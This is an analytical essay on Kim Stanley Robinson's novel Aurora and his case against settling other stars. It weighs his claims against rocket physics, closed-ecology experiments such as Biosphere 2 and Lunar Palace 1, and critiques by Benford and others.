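# Kim Stanley Robinson's Aurora and the case against settling other stars

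## What happens in Aurora, and what does Robinson say it shows?

*Aurora* (2015) is a science fiction novel by the American writer Kim Stanley Robinson about an attempt to settle the planetary system of another star. The attempt fails, and some of the travellers return to Earth. Robinson was already well known for his Mars trilogy, three novels from the 1990s in which people colonise Mars and slowly make it habitable, and he is still enthusiastic about exploring the solar system. But in essays and interviews he has argued, roughly in line with the events of *Aurora*, that people will not manage to live around other stars, or will have very little chance of it, and that Earth is the only home they should plan on.

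The travelers in *Aurora* live on a generation ship, a starship whose voyage lasts longer than a lifetime, so that descendants of the first crew arrive. Anyone who thinks about crewed star travel has to consider such ships because the stars are so far away. The novel's destination, Tau Ceti, is one of the nearest stars, but it is still about 12 light-years away, so the trip would take well over a century even at a tenth of the speed of light. In a January 2016 essay for Scientific American, *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*, Robinson wrote that Tau Ceti is 100 billion times farther away than the Moon. The correct figure is about 300 million, which is still large enough to support his point that so great a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind.

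Robinson disputes a saying by the early Russian rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, which he quotes as "Earth is humanity's cradle, but you're not meant to stay in your cradle forever." In *Hold the Starships*, a 2019 interview with the writer Fred Nadis, he said that Tsiolkovsky and everyone who agrees with the line are "simply wrong". In Tsiolkovsky's day, he said, even the distance to the stars was in dispute, and nobody knew about the effects of cosmic radiation or about the microbiome, the community of microbes that lives in and on a body. He objects most to the corollary that a species which stays at home has failed. He doesn't object to starship stories as fiction, and counts Gene Wolfe's among the best novels he has read. But the idea also appears outside fiction. In his inaugural address of January 2025, quoted in Noema's *The Mars Delusion*, Donald Trump spoke of a "manifest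 destiny into the stars", although the destination he named was Mars.

### The plot as an argument

Robinson joked that his working title was *The Big Mistake*. In the International Business Times' 2017 *Kim Stanley Robinson Interview*, he said he had always meant the story to show that "going to the stars" isn't possible, so it is fair to read the plot as a series of reasons why not.

Aurora begins with generous assumptions. The ship leaves in 2545 and travels at a tenth of light speed, a figure Robinson took from the literature on starship design. A faster ship would need more fuel to brake at the far end, and the weight of that fuel would make braking harder still. The novel's ship carries about 2,000 people and 24 biomes, which are enclosed samples of Earth's habitats. Robinson questioned staff at a NASA research centre and visited Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona, to get the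 details right.

About 160 years and seven generations later, the ship is nearing Tau Ceti and wearing out. Devi, who acts as its chief engineer without the title, finds faults faster than she can fix them. The bacteria are evolving faster than the larger organisms, and each generation scores lower on intelligence tests than the one before. The ship's rules limit where people may go and who may have children, and many passengers resent them. One character says that people living in "this can" must "get everything right or else everyone is dead", a line that *A Science Critique of Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* (Baxter, Benford and Miller, 2015) uses as its epigraph.

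When the settlers arrive, they face a dilemma that Robinson has since repeated in his own voice. A new world will be either alive or dead. If it is alive, they must share it with organisms that may poison them, because they have no means of sterilising a planet. If it is dead, they must terraform it, altering it until people can live on its surface unprotected. That would take centuries with only the power they brought, and the worn-out ship would have to keep them alive throughout. They may also be unable to tell whether the world is alive, as scientists still can't with Mars, and Robinson says they then wouldn't know which problem they face.

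The novel has one moon for each half of the dilemma. Aurora, which orbits the planet Tau Ceti e, has oxygen in its air and looks lifeless, but it harbours something like a prion (an infectious protein), which kills members of the landing party. When the other settlers try to return to the ship, people on board kill them in the airlock to keep the infection out, and fighting breaks out. The ship's artificial intelligence, which narrates most of the book and is gradually becoming self-aware, stops the violence by thinning the oxygen and separating the factions. It also reveals that another ship set out for Tau Ceti. Civil strife destroyed that ship, and the survivors' records had omitted it.

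The passengers can't agree on what to do next, so they split. One group stays to try terraforming Iris, a dead moon rather like Mars. The other, led by Devi's daughter Freya, refuels and heads for Earth. The two groups stay in touch for much of the return voyage, until the messages from Tau Ceti stop.

The voyage home is worse than the voyage out. Crops fail, famine follows, and the travellers survive only by freezing themselves with an untested method, which mostly works. They have no fuel to slow down, so they depend on the laser in the solar system that first launched the ship. People on Earth are busy with their own conflicts, and some of them despise the travellers as cowards, so they ignore the ship's requests for years. A private group finally switches the laser on, but too late to remove more than part of the ship's speed. The ship spends twelve years shedding the rest by swinging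 past the Sun and planets. Robinson told Christopher Cokinos, in *On Recreating Earth* (2016), that the problem of slowing down struck him as a new story for science fiction, and that he had to bring the ship in much more slowly than he first imagined to make it possible.

During those years the ship's AI reads humanity's communications to learn why people launched the ship. It finds little beyond a wish to expand, and calls its builders "criminally negligent narcissists". Robinson makes the same complaint more mildly in his *Scientific American* essay, where he says that the first crew might volunteer to be experimental subjects but their descendants could not. The AI drops its passengers off at Earth and is lost on a last pass by the Sun. Jochi, the only survivor of the landing party, who has lived in quarantine since the landing, is lost with it.

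Back on Earth, Freya hears a speaker at a conference declare that humanity will go on sending ships however many people die, and she attacks him. Later she joins a group rebuilding beaches lost to the rising sea, and the book closes with her learning to swim and surf. By then some of the characters have taken up a mantra, quoted in Robinson's interview with e-flux, that "life is a planetary thing", but they and Freya are in the minority. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford points out in his review that the new freezing technique leads to new expeditions to the stars, over the returning crew's objections.

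### How strong is the claim?

Robinson told Nadis that *Aurora* "does fairly sum up my views", though he added that one case can't be comprehensive. Those views are hard to pin down because he has stated them more strongly in some places than in others.

Robinson's harshest statement came before the novel. Benford quotes him as telling *Scientific American* in 2012 that thinking about starships is "a joke and a waste of time". He was mildest in an online chat on io9, which Kimon (2016) reprinted in *There Is No Planet B!*, a post on a site devoted to Robinson's work. There he said that star travel is not "absolutely impossible" in the way that time travel is, and that it could be a project for the year 5000. He thought people might solve the problems in the novel "over the long, long haul", and said that going would be good if they could do it.

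Robinson's other statements fall in between, and they don't get steadily stronger or weaker over time. In *Scientific American* in 2016, he called the project "not an outright impossibility" but gave it very poor chances. In the Cokinos interview of the same year, he said the whole idea "is not going to happen", and a few paragraphs later he called the trip and the settlement together "the functional equivalent of an impossibility". He told the *International Business Times* in a single answer that it isn't possible and that "we probably can't do it". By 2019 he was calling some of the problems unsolvable, meaning that no future technology he believes in could solve them, but he added that "here my judgment may be wrong".

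Some of this is just the looseness of interviews, and most of it can be reconciled. Robinson thinks a crew would have to overcome physical, biological, ecological, sociological and psychological obstacles, but he doesn't think a law of physics forbids the voyage. He gives no numbers. As an illustration, if there were five independent obstacles and an even chance of overcoming each, the chance of overcoming all five would be one in 32. The obstacles are probably not independent, though, since people who had learned to run a sealed ecology for centuries would probably have learned a good deal about running its society too. The odds also change as people practise.

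Robinson's io9 remark can't be reconciled with his 2019 one. Either the problems may be solved over a few thousand years or no believable technology will ever solve them. Robinson himself says that humanity has five billion years before the Sun burns up the Earth, though the Sun's slow brightening will probably end complex life much sooner, in something like a billion years. On either timescale, waiting until the year 5000 is a negligible delay. The mild version is therefore an argument about timing, and someone who hopes that humanity will eventually fill the galaxy could accept all of it. Only the strong version rules that future out, and it rests on a novelist's forecast of what technology can't do, which he concedes could be mistaken.

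### What would have to come first

The *Scientific American* essay is the most careful statement of the position, and the most conditional. Natalie Zutter (2016), in *There is No Planet B*, noticed the difference at the time. An essay Robinson had published on the website Boing Boing a few months earlier made it sound as if there were no alternative to Earth at all, while this one laid down terms. An ethical attempt, Robinson writes, would have many preconditions, and he lists three of them:

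- a demonstrably sustainable civilisation on Earth, which would teach much of what the builders of a ship need to know
- long practice with an ark in orbit around the Sun, where the crew could make repairs and learn from mistakes until they had a working proof of concept
- extensive robotic exploration of nearby planetary systems, to find out whether any of them is suitable

Robinson expects the preparation to take several centuries. He calls the first item, sustainability on Earth, necessary but not sufficient, and he argues for it less than for the others. A planet has huge reserves of air, water and soil to absorb mistakes, and a ship has hardly any, so a society could look after Earth well and still not know how to keep a ship habitable. It would learn most of that from the test ark. Sustainability on Earth still matters because a project lasting centuries needs a civilisation that lasts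 as long.

### "No Planet B"

Robinson ends the essay by saying that without sustainability here, "there is no Planet B", the slogan he uses most. His argument is about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care of something when they believe they are insured against losing it. In the Boing Boing essay he wrote that people would have nowhere else to go after wrecking Earth, and that they need to remember this so they don't get "sloppy" in looking after it. He told Cokinos that believing otherwise makes people see their only life-support system as replaceable.

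Benford replies that he doesn't know anyone who believes this, least of all among people interested in interstellar exploration. That is a reasonable challenge, and Robinson offers examples more than evidence. One is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to build a city on Mars. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked in 2016 about Mars as a lifeboat, Robinson called the idea wrong "in both a practical and a moral sense". But he doesn't show that wanting a backup in case of disaster makes people careless with Earth. Still, this part of his case doesn't depend on the stars being out of reach for ever, since a refuge that might open in the year 5000 is no use to anyone facing a climate crisis now.

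Robinson thinks people hold on to the idea of settling other stars because it fills a gap left by religion. Once people stop believing in an afterlife, he said in an interview with the magazine Public Books, "the species going cosmic" becomes the secular replacement. He told Nadis that people fear death and that science has taken away the assurance of an immortal soul, so some look for a story in which at least the species lives on, and others hope to copy their minds into computers. He called this "my theory" and wondered aloud whether part of it was unfair.

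This may well be right about some people's psychology, but it has no bearing on whether a ship could reach Tau Ceti, since people can want something for bad reasons and still be able to get it. Robinson has a separate reply to those whose concern really is survival. He says the species is most likely to survive on Earth for as long as the planet lasts, so they should be working on sustainability. He also thinks that life and mind are probably common in the universe, so the cosmos "doesn't need us" to spread them. Finally, he offers the conjecture that life may wither away from its home planet, which would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a vast, old galaxy shows no sign of other civilisations.

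### Mars, then and now

Robinson still supports space exploration. He calls space science "an Earth science" because studying other planets helps people manage this one, and he prefers that it be done on the model of NASA, a public agency. He compares living on other planets to living in Antarctica. Scientists would spend months or years in small bases on Mars and elsewhere and then go home. Tourists might follow, and permanent residents would come much later, if at all. The main difference from Tau Ceti is that Earth stays within reach, so people could stay away from a Martian microbe if it turned out to be dangerous.

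Robinson has grown more cautious about settling Mars since he wrote the Mars trilogy. He points out that the soil contains perchlorates, which are poisonous to people. There is also less nitrogen than scientists expected, and microbes may survive deep underground. Terraforming takes about 200 years in the novels, but by 2017 he was saying it might take ten thousand. He still thought it a wonderful project, provided that a healthy civilisation on Earth came first.

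His recent remarks are blunter. In October 2025 he said that "given the situation on Earth, Mars is largely a distraction" (Magzter, *'Mars can't save you,' says Kim Stanley Robinson*). The same month he told the *Financial Times* that if everyone on Earth died, a city on Mars would be "doomed to a slow death" (quoted in Kimon, *A long-expected update*). In March 2026 *New Scientist* ran an interview under a headline in which he "calls 'bullshit'" on emigrating to Mars (listed on KimStanleyRobinson.info, 2026). He has also told the magazine *Imagine5* that he is not in favour of today's Mars programmes because the climate crisis takes precedence.

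That is a change from 2019, when he called sending people to Mars to set up scientific bases "a very good project". The change seems to be mostly in priority and tone. He had already called Musk's plan "bad science fiction" in 2016, when he gave the same reasons he gives now, poisonous soil and dependence on Earth. He doesn't take back his older claim about the stars in these remarks or make clear which version of it he holds.

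## Could a ship's ecology and its people last for centuries?

Robinson's case against the voyage starts with distance. The trip would take centuries, so the crew couldn't live on packed supplies as astronauts do. They would need an ark with a closed ecology, a sealed system of people, plants and animals that recycles its own air, water, food and waste. Robinson told Cokinos that any such system "will be too small to function over the centuries required", and he presented this as a scientific result.

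### Large enough and fast enough

Robinson compares the distances to Tau Ceti and the Moon incorrectly, but the error does little to weaken the argument, because the travel time follows from the distance to Tau Ceti, which he correctly gives as 12 light-years.

His error about fuel matters more, because it is part of his main dilemma. An ark has to be large for its ecology to be stable and small for it to be fast. In Scientific American he says that a bigger ark needs "proportionally more fuel" to slow itself down, and he calls this a vicious circle. But the share of a ship that has to be fuel doesn't depend on its size. The rocket equation is

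Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the ship's mass before and after the burn. Only the ratio of the masses appears. The novel's ship is 76% fuel, so its mass ratio is 100/24, or 4.17, and the natural logarithm of that is 1.43. To lose a tenth of light speed it therefore needs an exhaust at about 7% of light speed, as Baxter, Benford and Miller worked out. A ship ten times heavier with the same engine technology would also be 76% fuel.

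Raising the ship's speed does create a vicious circle. Doubling the change in speed squares the mass ratio, which raises the fuel from 76% of the ship's mass to 94%. A slower exhaust also raises the fuel share. Project Daedalus, a 1978 British design for an uncrewed fusion probe, assumed an exhaust about half as fast as the novel's. With that engine, the novel's ship would have to be about 95% fuel.

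Robinson's dilemma still holds, but only for total energy, which grows in proportion to a ship's mass and to the square of its speed. With the same energy, a ship 100 times heavier travels at a tenth of the speed, so a 120-year trip to Tau Ceti would take 1,200 years. Baxter and colleagues put the mass of the novel's ship very roughly at 74 million tonnes and estimate that the laser launching it would need about 100,000 terawatts, several thousand times the power humanity uses today. Les Johnson of NASA, quoted by Centauri Dreams, thinks that a crewed ship needs at least fusion engines and that the technology is perhaps 100 to 200 years away.

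So designers would have to trade size against time. Robinson suspects that the two demands leave only "a non-existent middle". Whether he is right depends on how small an ecology can be and still keep people alive, which we can't learn from rocketry.

### Why a small ecology might fail

Robinson expects "metabolic rifts and choke points" even in very efficient recycling. One possible cause is nutrient lock-up. Living things reuse the same atoms of carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, but some atoms end up in forms that organisms can't use. Phosphorus, for example, can bind to minerals that roots can't draw on. On Earth, weathering rock slowly replaces what is lost, and the reserves are so large that the delay does no harm. A ship has a fixed stock, so a small, steady loss of one essential element eventually causes a shortage, however much remains of everything else.

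He also blames entropy and the second law of thermodynamics, which is less convincing. The second law doesn't stop a system from recycling its matter indefinitely if it has a supply of energy and can get rid of heat. Earth's biosphere has done this for billions of years. A ship could do it too, for as long as its reactor and fuel lasted.

Microbes evolve faster than larger organisms. A bacterium that divides once a day would go through about 62,000 generations on the way to Tau Ceti, while the people went through seven. Bacteria outpace people by the same margin on Earth, but aboard the ship every host population is small, with less genetic variety to resist a new strain, and a failed crop can't be replaced from outside. Small populations also have an advantage, because some diseases run out of people to infect. Measles dies out in isolated populations of less than a few hundred thousand.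 Robinson has a reason to expect trouble from microbes, but he hasn't shown that it would be fatal.

His other appeal is to island biogeography, the study of how area and isolation govern how many species a habitat can keep. Its best-known rule is the species-area relation:

S = cAᶻ

The species-area relation is S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant for the kind of organism and region, and z determines how steeply the number of species rises with area. For islands, z is often around 0.25. Suppose an island of 40,000 square kilometres has 1,000 plant species. An island of 4 square kilometres, the size of one of the novel's biomes, has a ten-thousandth of the area, so the relation predicts 1,000 × (1/10,000)^0.25, or 100 species. The prediction would be about 250 species with a z of 0.15 and about 40 with a z of 0.35.

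A ship left to itself would probably do worse, because new arrivals replace some of the species that an island loses and a ship gets none. But the relation describes wild species that nobody looks after. Farmers and zookeepers keep plants and animals in spaces where they would never last unaided, and a crew could restock from frozen seeds and embryos. The relation also can't be used to work out how many species people need. Baxter and colleagues point out that one wolf pack can use 35 square kilometres. Each biome has about half a square kilometre of wilderness, so the wolves in the novel are implausible. The crew could live without wolves, but not without whatever keeps the soil fertile, and nobody has a full list of what does.

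### Biosphere 2

The best test of a species-rich closed ecology is still Biosphere 2, where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Its 1.2 hectares of glass covered a farm and small versions of a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh and an ocean with a coral reef. The building exchanged almost no matter with the outside but drew plenty of energy from it. According to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, its generators supplied 700 kilowatts on average, nearly 90 for each person.

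Biosphere 2's crew grew 80% of their food and drank the same water many times over, according to Discover's *Life Under the Bubble*, 18 years before NASA announced total water recycling on the International Space Station. The biggest failure was the air. Over the first 16 months oxygen fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide, but the carbon dioxide wasn't building up as fast as the oxygen was disappearing. *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (Nelson, 2018) recounts that researchers eventually traced much of the missing oxygen to the building's untreated concrete, which was absorbing the carbon dioxide. This was the kind of lock-up Robinson has in mind. The designers hadn't foreseen that the concrete would cause it, but the next builders can avoid the problem.

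More than a third of the species died out, including most of the vertebrates and all the pollinating insects, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *A desert experiment gone awry*. Vines smothered the crops, cockroaches and ants flourished, and trees grew brittle because there was too little wind to strengthen their wood. Nelson, one of the eight, explains that the designers expected some losses and put in extra species, hoping at least one would survive to fill each ecological role, but none of the pollinating insects did.

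Small systems change quickly. According to Nelson, carbon stays in Earth's atmosphere for about three years, but inside Biosphere 2 it stayed for one to four days, and the carbon dioxide level could swing by 600 or 700 parts per million within a day. The crew cut and stored vegetation to keep that level down in the dark months. Robinson's ship has about thirty times as much living area per person, which should make it steadier, though still far less steady than a planet.

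### Sealed habitats since then

Later engineers have mostly built simpler systems. Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, covers 160 square metres and relies on a few dozen crops, mealworms for protein and microbes to break down waste. Three people lived in it for 105 days in 2014. According to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, its plants could absorb carbon dioxide as fast as one man and two women produced it, but not as fast as three men did, so the system had little margin.

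*A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of Lunar Palace 1's longest trial, which lasted 370 days and ended in 2018. Two crews of four took turns, and nobody stayed longer than 200 days at a stretch. The system recycled all its oxygen and water and produced 73% of the food by dry weight. The second crew breathed out more carbon dioxide than the first, and the gas rose high enough to slow the growth of the plants meant to remove it. The operators brought it down by adjusting the lights and the waste fermenters. Beihang University's *"Lunar Palace 1" bioregenerative life support system* (2026) still lists the trial's 370 days and 98.2% closure, the share of material recycled, as the record for experiments of this kind. Most of that material is water, so the percentage overstates how close the system came to producing all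 its own food.

But imperfect recycling may not matter much on a large ship. If 2,000 people each ate 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day and took 27% of it from stores, they would use about 20,000 tonnes in 170 years. That is a tiny part of a ship weighing tens of millions of tonnes. The elements in the stored food would last even after the food itself had spoiled. It would be harder to predict which elements would run short.

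Other trials have been shorter or less tightly sealed. In a 180-day Chinese trial with four people in 2016, the operators ventilated the cabins whenever oxygen fell below 19%, according to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*. In October 2025 one man spent two weeks in a restored test module at Biosphere 2 with 144 dwarf pea plants, and harvested them on the eighth day to measure how much carbon dioxide they had been removing. The University of Arizona's *Biosphere 2's SAM to become testing ground for next-generation space habitats* lists wheat, rice and potatoes among the crops still to be tested. This work is careful, but it is very far from a ship that could support people for centuries.

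The record consists of a few small experiments, partly because so few people have tried, and it would be a mistake to read it as decades of failure. In *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025) complain that NASA cancelled its main programme after 2004 and demolished the test complex, and that China's is now the only official programme pursuing a fully integrated system.

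If a sealed habitat fails within months, its design won't last for centuries. Success in a trial of a year or two is weaker evidence, though better than the short duration suggests, because at Biosphere 2's pace carbon would pass through the air hundreds of times in two years. Corrosion, the slow loss of trace elements and the evolution of pests would barely have begun by then.

Showing that a habitat can last would also take a lot of testing. If the chance of fatal breakdown is the same every year, it must be no more than about 0.06% a year for the habitat to have a 90% chance of lasting 170 years. Establishing that with 95% confidence from trouble-free running alone would take about 4,800 habitat-years, such as 100 test arks running for 48 years each. Engineers could shorten this by testing parts separately and learning from near misses, but Robinson's demand for long practice in an ark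 near the Sun looks reasonable, and one ark may not be enough. None of this supports his stronger claim that a closed ecology *will* be too small, and nobody has run the experiment that would show it.

### Radiation, gravity and the microbiome

Away from Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field, cosmic rays would give an unshielded crew more than two hundred times the natural dose people get on the ground. Porterfield and colleagues count the effects of deep-space radiation on living things among the critical gaps in knowledge. Enough mass will stop most of the radiation. The Stanford Torus, a 1975 design for a rotating space habitat, would weigh 10 million tonnes, of which 9.9 million are shielding. Radiation therefore mostly adds to the energy needed to move the ship. Large ships need less shielding relative to their living space, because the shield grows with the surface while the living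 space grows with the volume. The novel's ship saves mass by using its fuel as a shield, but the engines burn that fuel during the twenty years of braking.

Gravity should be an easier problem to solve. The ship spins to produce 0.83 of Earth's gravity, and spinning about 10% faster would produce full Earth gravity, if the structure could bear the load. Low gravity is a worse problem for people who settle on a small moon, because they can't increase the moon's gravity.

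Robinson adds the microbiome, and says that about 80% of the DNA in our bodies isn't human. That figure doesn't match any of the obvious ways of counting. Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated in 2016 that a typical adult has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, so slightly more than half the cells are bacterial. Only about 3 trillion of the human cells carry a full set of DNA, because most are red blood cells, which have no nucleus. But a full human set has about 6.4 billion base pairs and a bacterium has only a few million, so roughly 99% of the DNA in the body is human. If we count different genes instead, well over 90% are microbial, because one person's gut bacteria carry hundreds of thousands and the human genome has about 20,000.

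People depend on their microbes for health, and a ship might permanently lose some of those microbes. It is unclear how harmful that would be. Laboratories have bred mice without microbes for many generations, though the animals have weak immune systems and need special diets. For people, the evidence comes from the Lunar Palace crews. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of human gut microbiota*, say that the stability of gut microbes in such habitats remains "poorly understood".

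### Work, births and rule

Robinson thinks life aboard would be oppressive even if everyone stayed healthy. The crew would have to keep their numbers between a minimum and a maximum and fill every essential job, so people couldn't freely choose how many children to have or what work to do. He concludes that the ship would require "something like a totalitarian state", which would be unlikely to stay stable for generations.

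The premise about births is sound. If women had 1.5 children each, as in many rich countries today, 2,000 people would shrink to fewer than 300 in six generations, and with 2.5 each they would grow to about 5,700. Someone would have to manage the birth rate, but that could mean anything from generous childcare to forced sterilisation, and a ship with spare room could use gentler methods. People would also have to work, but so do most people on Earth, and a crew could fill unpopular jobs by rota or with higher pay.

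Nothing in Robinson's premises requires a totalitarian state, one that tries to control what people think and say as well as what they do. A better reason to fear tyranny is that whoever controls the air can control everyone aboard, and dissidents can't leave. The novel's AI uses this power to end the fighting by reducing the oxygen. Benford draws the opposite lesson from the fighting. He argues that the passengers kill each other because the ship has no captain and no discipline.

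Experiments with isolated crews can't show whether a ship's people could last for centuries. On 31 October 2026 four people came out of a simulated Mars base at NASA's Johnson Space Center after 378 days without windows or real-time calls home, according to Loggins (2026) in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*. They completed the mission, as an earlier crew had in 2023 and 2024. The Biosphere 2 crew had serious tensions, but Nelson says that nobody sabotaged anything, because they all knew the building was keeping them alive. These were small groups of chosen adults who knew when they would get out. They could also leave early in an emergency, as one member of a 254-day Russian-led trial did after an injury, according to *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission*.

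Remote islands are a closer comparison for a community with children and old people. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, was settled in 1816 and has a couple of hundred residents. A volcano forced the islanders to leave in 1961, but most chose to return two years later. The *Bounty* mutineers settled Pitcairn in 1790, and their first decade there was murderous. In 2004 a court convicted several Pitcairn men of sexual offences going back many years. Small, isolated societies can therefore last for generations without a totalitarian state, but they can also hide serious abuse. Both islands also had contact with passing ships, which a starship would not have.

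### The descendants' consent

One of the Mars volunteers, Ellen Ellis, described the year as "living in captivity of our own free will", in The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026). The first generation on an ark could say the same, but their children couldn't. Robinson calls the inhabitants "lab animals", and says the later generations would live in rooms a trillion times smaller than Earth with no chance of escape. (For the novel's ship the ratio of surface areas is nearer five million, which is hardly more comforting.)

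The philosopher Edward Regis had already replied to this objection in 1985, in the collection *Interstellar Migration and the Human Experience*, arguing that no child consents to its birthplace, on Earth or anywhere else. Benford makes the same point about emigrants, who seldom ask their descendants' opinion. This shows that lack of consent alone can't make the voyage wrong, because it would make having any children wrong too.

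But parents still have duties about the conditions they bring children into. An emigrant's child can usually move on or go back, while a child born on the ark has to stay and help run the ship or die with everyone else. Defenders of the voyage can answer that these children would never have existed if their ancestors had stayed on Earth, so the voyage doesn't make them worse off, provided their lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem and disagree about how much it excuses, though few would accept it as an excuse for a ship that was likely to starve its passengers in the fourth generation.

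The moral objection therefore depends heavily on the practical ones. If an ark were as safe and pleasant as a decent small town, being born there would restrict people but probably not wrong them. Robinson's test ark near the Sun could also provide evidence on this, because its inhabitants could leave. If most people born there chose to stay as adults, the builders of a starship would have some reason to think that later generations would accept life aboard. If most left, it would be very hard to justify sending a ship that nobody could leave.

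## Is the novel a fair test of interstellar settlement?

Literary reviewers mostly loved *Aurora*. The novelist Adam Roberts praised it warmly in the *Guardian*. Alan Cheuse called it a "near-perfect marriage of the technical and the psychological" in his radio review, WAMC's *'Aurora' Journeys In A New Direction* (2015). Gary K. Wolfe thought the ending would remind some readers "more of Virginia Woolf than of Heinlein" (*Gary K. Wolfe reviews Kim Stanley Robinson*, 2015).

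The novel infuriated many people who want humanity to reach the stars. Robinson said that the responses included "some really, really angry ones", according to Kimon. The reviewer in Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* found the novel well written but wanted to throw it against the wall because of its thesis. A reader who commented on Zutter's article loved the book but felt "a visceral rage" at Robinson's arguments.

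The angry readers were judging *Aurora* as an argument, as Robinson intended. He told Nadis that some of his characters' problems are particular to their situation, but that many would face "anyone trying the same things". His critics think his argument relies too heavily on the particular problems.

### A living world or a dead one

Robinson's dilemma of arrival, with its living world and its dead one, is supposed to be one of the general problems.

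One of the novel's characters assumes that a living world will be poisonous. In *Scientific American*, Robinson says only that contact with alien life could be anything "from innocuous to fatal". The settlers would have to stay in the ship while they found out which. In a favourable review, *Destination, not Destiny*, Johnson also points out that people can breathe only a narrow range of gas mixtures, and that they evolved alongside the plants and animals they digest. Settlers could wear masks and grow food under glass, but they would still be living in a sealed habitat.

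A dead world needs terraforming, and Robinson's estimate that this would take centuries looks optimistic. Matching Earth's sea-level oxygen pressure on a world the size of Mars would take about 800 trillion tonnes of oxygen. Earth's plants and algae give off roughly 300 billion tonnes a year beyond what they use themselves. A biosphere as productive as Earth's would need about 2,700 years to produce enough, even if nothing else consumed the oxygen. Baxter and colleagues reply that a few thousand years hardly matter in a galaxy that is billions of years old. That is a good answer for a species that can wait, but not for a crew who have already arrived in a worn-out ship.

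On the ground, though, the crew could dig up more of whatever was running short, which they couldn't do in flight, so their shelter wouldn't have to recycle everything. Commenters on Boing Boing's *Our Generation Ships Will Sink* also suggested sending robots ahead to prepare the planet. The machines would have to work for millennia without human help, but nobody's life would depend on them in the meantime.

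Robinson tells a full story only about the living world. Strange Horizons notes that he never reveals the fate of the people who stay to terraform the dead moon, because the ship narrates the book and has left for Earth. Their messages eventually stop, which could mean the colony died or its transmitter broke.

### Benford's charge

Benford writes that *Aurora* has "the feel of a fixed game". He numbers four "plot fixes":

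1. The moon Aurora has as much oxygen as Earth but apparently no life to produce it, and the expedition's scientists see nothing wrong with this.
2. A pathogen has evolved on a world without any other biology.
3. The ship's computers suddenly develop into a mind that understands people and leads them like "a wise Moses".
4. People on Earth invent a way of freezing the travellers midway through the return voyage, in time to save the main characters.

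The first two fixes ruin the settlement, but the other two rescue the travellers. Without the AI they might have gone on killing each other, and without the freezing method they would have starved. Robinson does seem to have rigged the story, but he rigged it both against the colonists and for them, because he needed the colony to fail and some of them to get home.

The oxygen is also less absurd than Benford suggests. Robinson attributes it to ultraviolet light splitting water vapour into hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen, being light, would then escape to space. Baxter and colleagues object that this would take an enormous amount of ultraviolet, and that the remaining oxygen would react with the rocks or also be lost to space. But in 2014 the planetary scientists Robin Wordsworth and Raymond Pierrehumbert argued that a planet with little nitrogen could build up an oxygen atmosphere this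 way. stevebowers (2015), posting on a science fiction forum, added that a deep global ocean would keep the oxygen away from the rock, though Aurora has land.

Benford's criticism of the scientists is stronger. Life is the best-known source of an oxygen-rich atmosphere, so a careful expedition would have suspected life from the start. It could have kept laboratory animals on the surface for years before letting anyone land. The deaths on Aurora resulted partly from a bad decision that another crew might avoid.

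Benford accepts more of the dilemma than his tone implies. He cites the physicist Paul Davies, who thinks that fitting people into an alien biosphere would be very hard because so much of the biology would be incompatible. Benford complains that Robinson could have written about that problem but instead invented a strange germ on an empty moon.

### Checking the science

The novelist Stephen Baxter, the physicist James Benford (Gregory's twin brother) and the neuroscientist Joseph Miller went through the book's science in more detail. Robinson never states the ship's mass in tonnes, so they scaled up the structure of the Stanford Torus, a 1975 habitat design, to the size of one of the ship's rings and got 7.4 million tonnes. Robinson says that each ring is a tenth of the total, so the whole ship comes to 74 million tonnes. They warn that this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. A reader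 replied that Devi, the engineer, calls the ship 12 orders of magnitude smaller than Earth. If she means mass, the ship weighs 6 billion tonnes, about 80 times their figure.

Even the lighter ship is extremely hard to launch. The laser power they calculate, about 100,000 terawatts, is close to all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Before the laser takes over, two magnetic fields squeeze together and fling the ship forward. When James Benford tried something similar with a coil and a screwdriver as a graduate student, less than 1% of the energy went into moving the screwdriver. In the novel, this launch subjects the crew to 10 g, ten times Earth's gravity, over 200 million miles, and kills five of them. Covering that distance from rest at a steady 10 g would take about 22 hours, which nobody would survive.

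The ship's fusion engine burns helium-3, which is very rare. Baxter and colleagues calculate that the ship would need 22.5 million tonnes, more than 20 times their estimate of the Moon's entire supply. The crew would have to extract it from the atmospheres of giant planets, and those who return must do this again at Tau Ceti with no industry. Robinson deals with this in a remark that "volatiles came from the gas giants".

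The final braking is impossible. After the laser has slowed the ship as much as it can, the ship is still moving at 3% of light speed, or 9,000 kilometres a second. Robinson has it lose the rest by swinging repeatedly past the Sun and planets. But the ship could return for a second pass only if the first slowed it enough for the Sun's gravity to hold it, and Baxter and colleagues estimate that this would mean losing 99% of its speed. At 9,000 kilometres a second, even a path that grazed the Sun would bend by only about a quarter of a degree, so the ship would fly out of the solar system. Robinson reduced the ship's speed in the novel after consulting friends at NASA, but it is still far too fast for this manoeuvre.

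Baxter and colleagues count these errors against Robinson because they think a polemic needs credible details. But the errors make the voyage easier than it would be. With the physics corrected, the travellers would have died at launch or flown past Earth without stopping. The errors are therefore an odd reason for optimism about starships, unless someone has a better design in mind.

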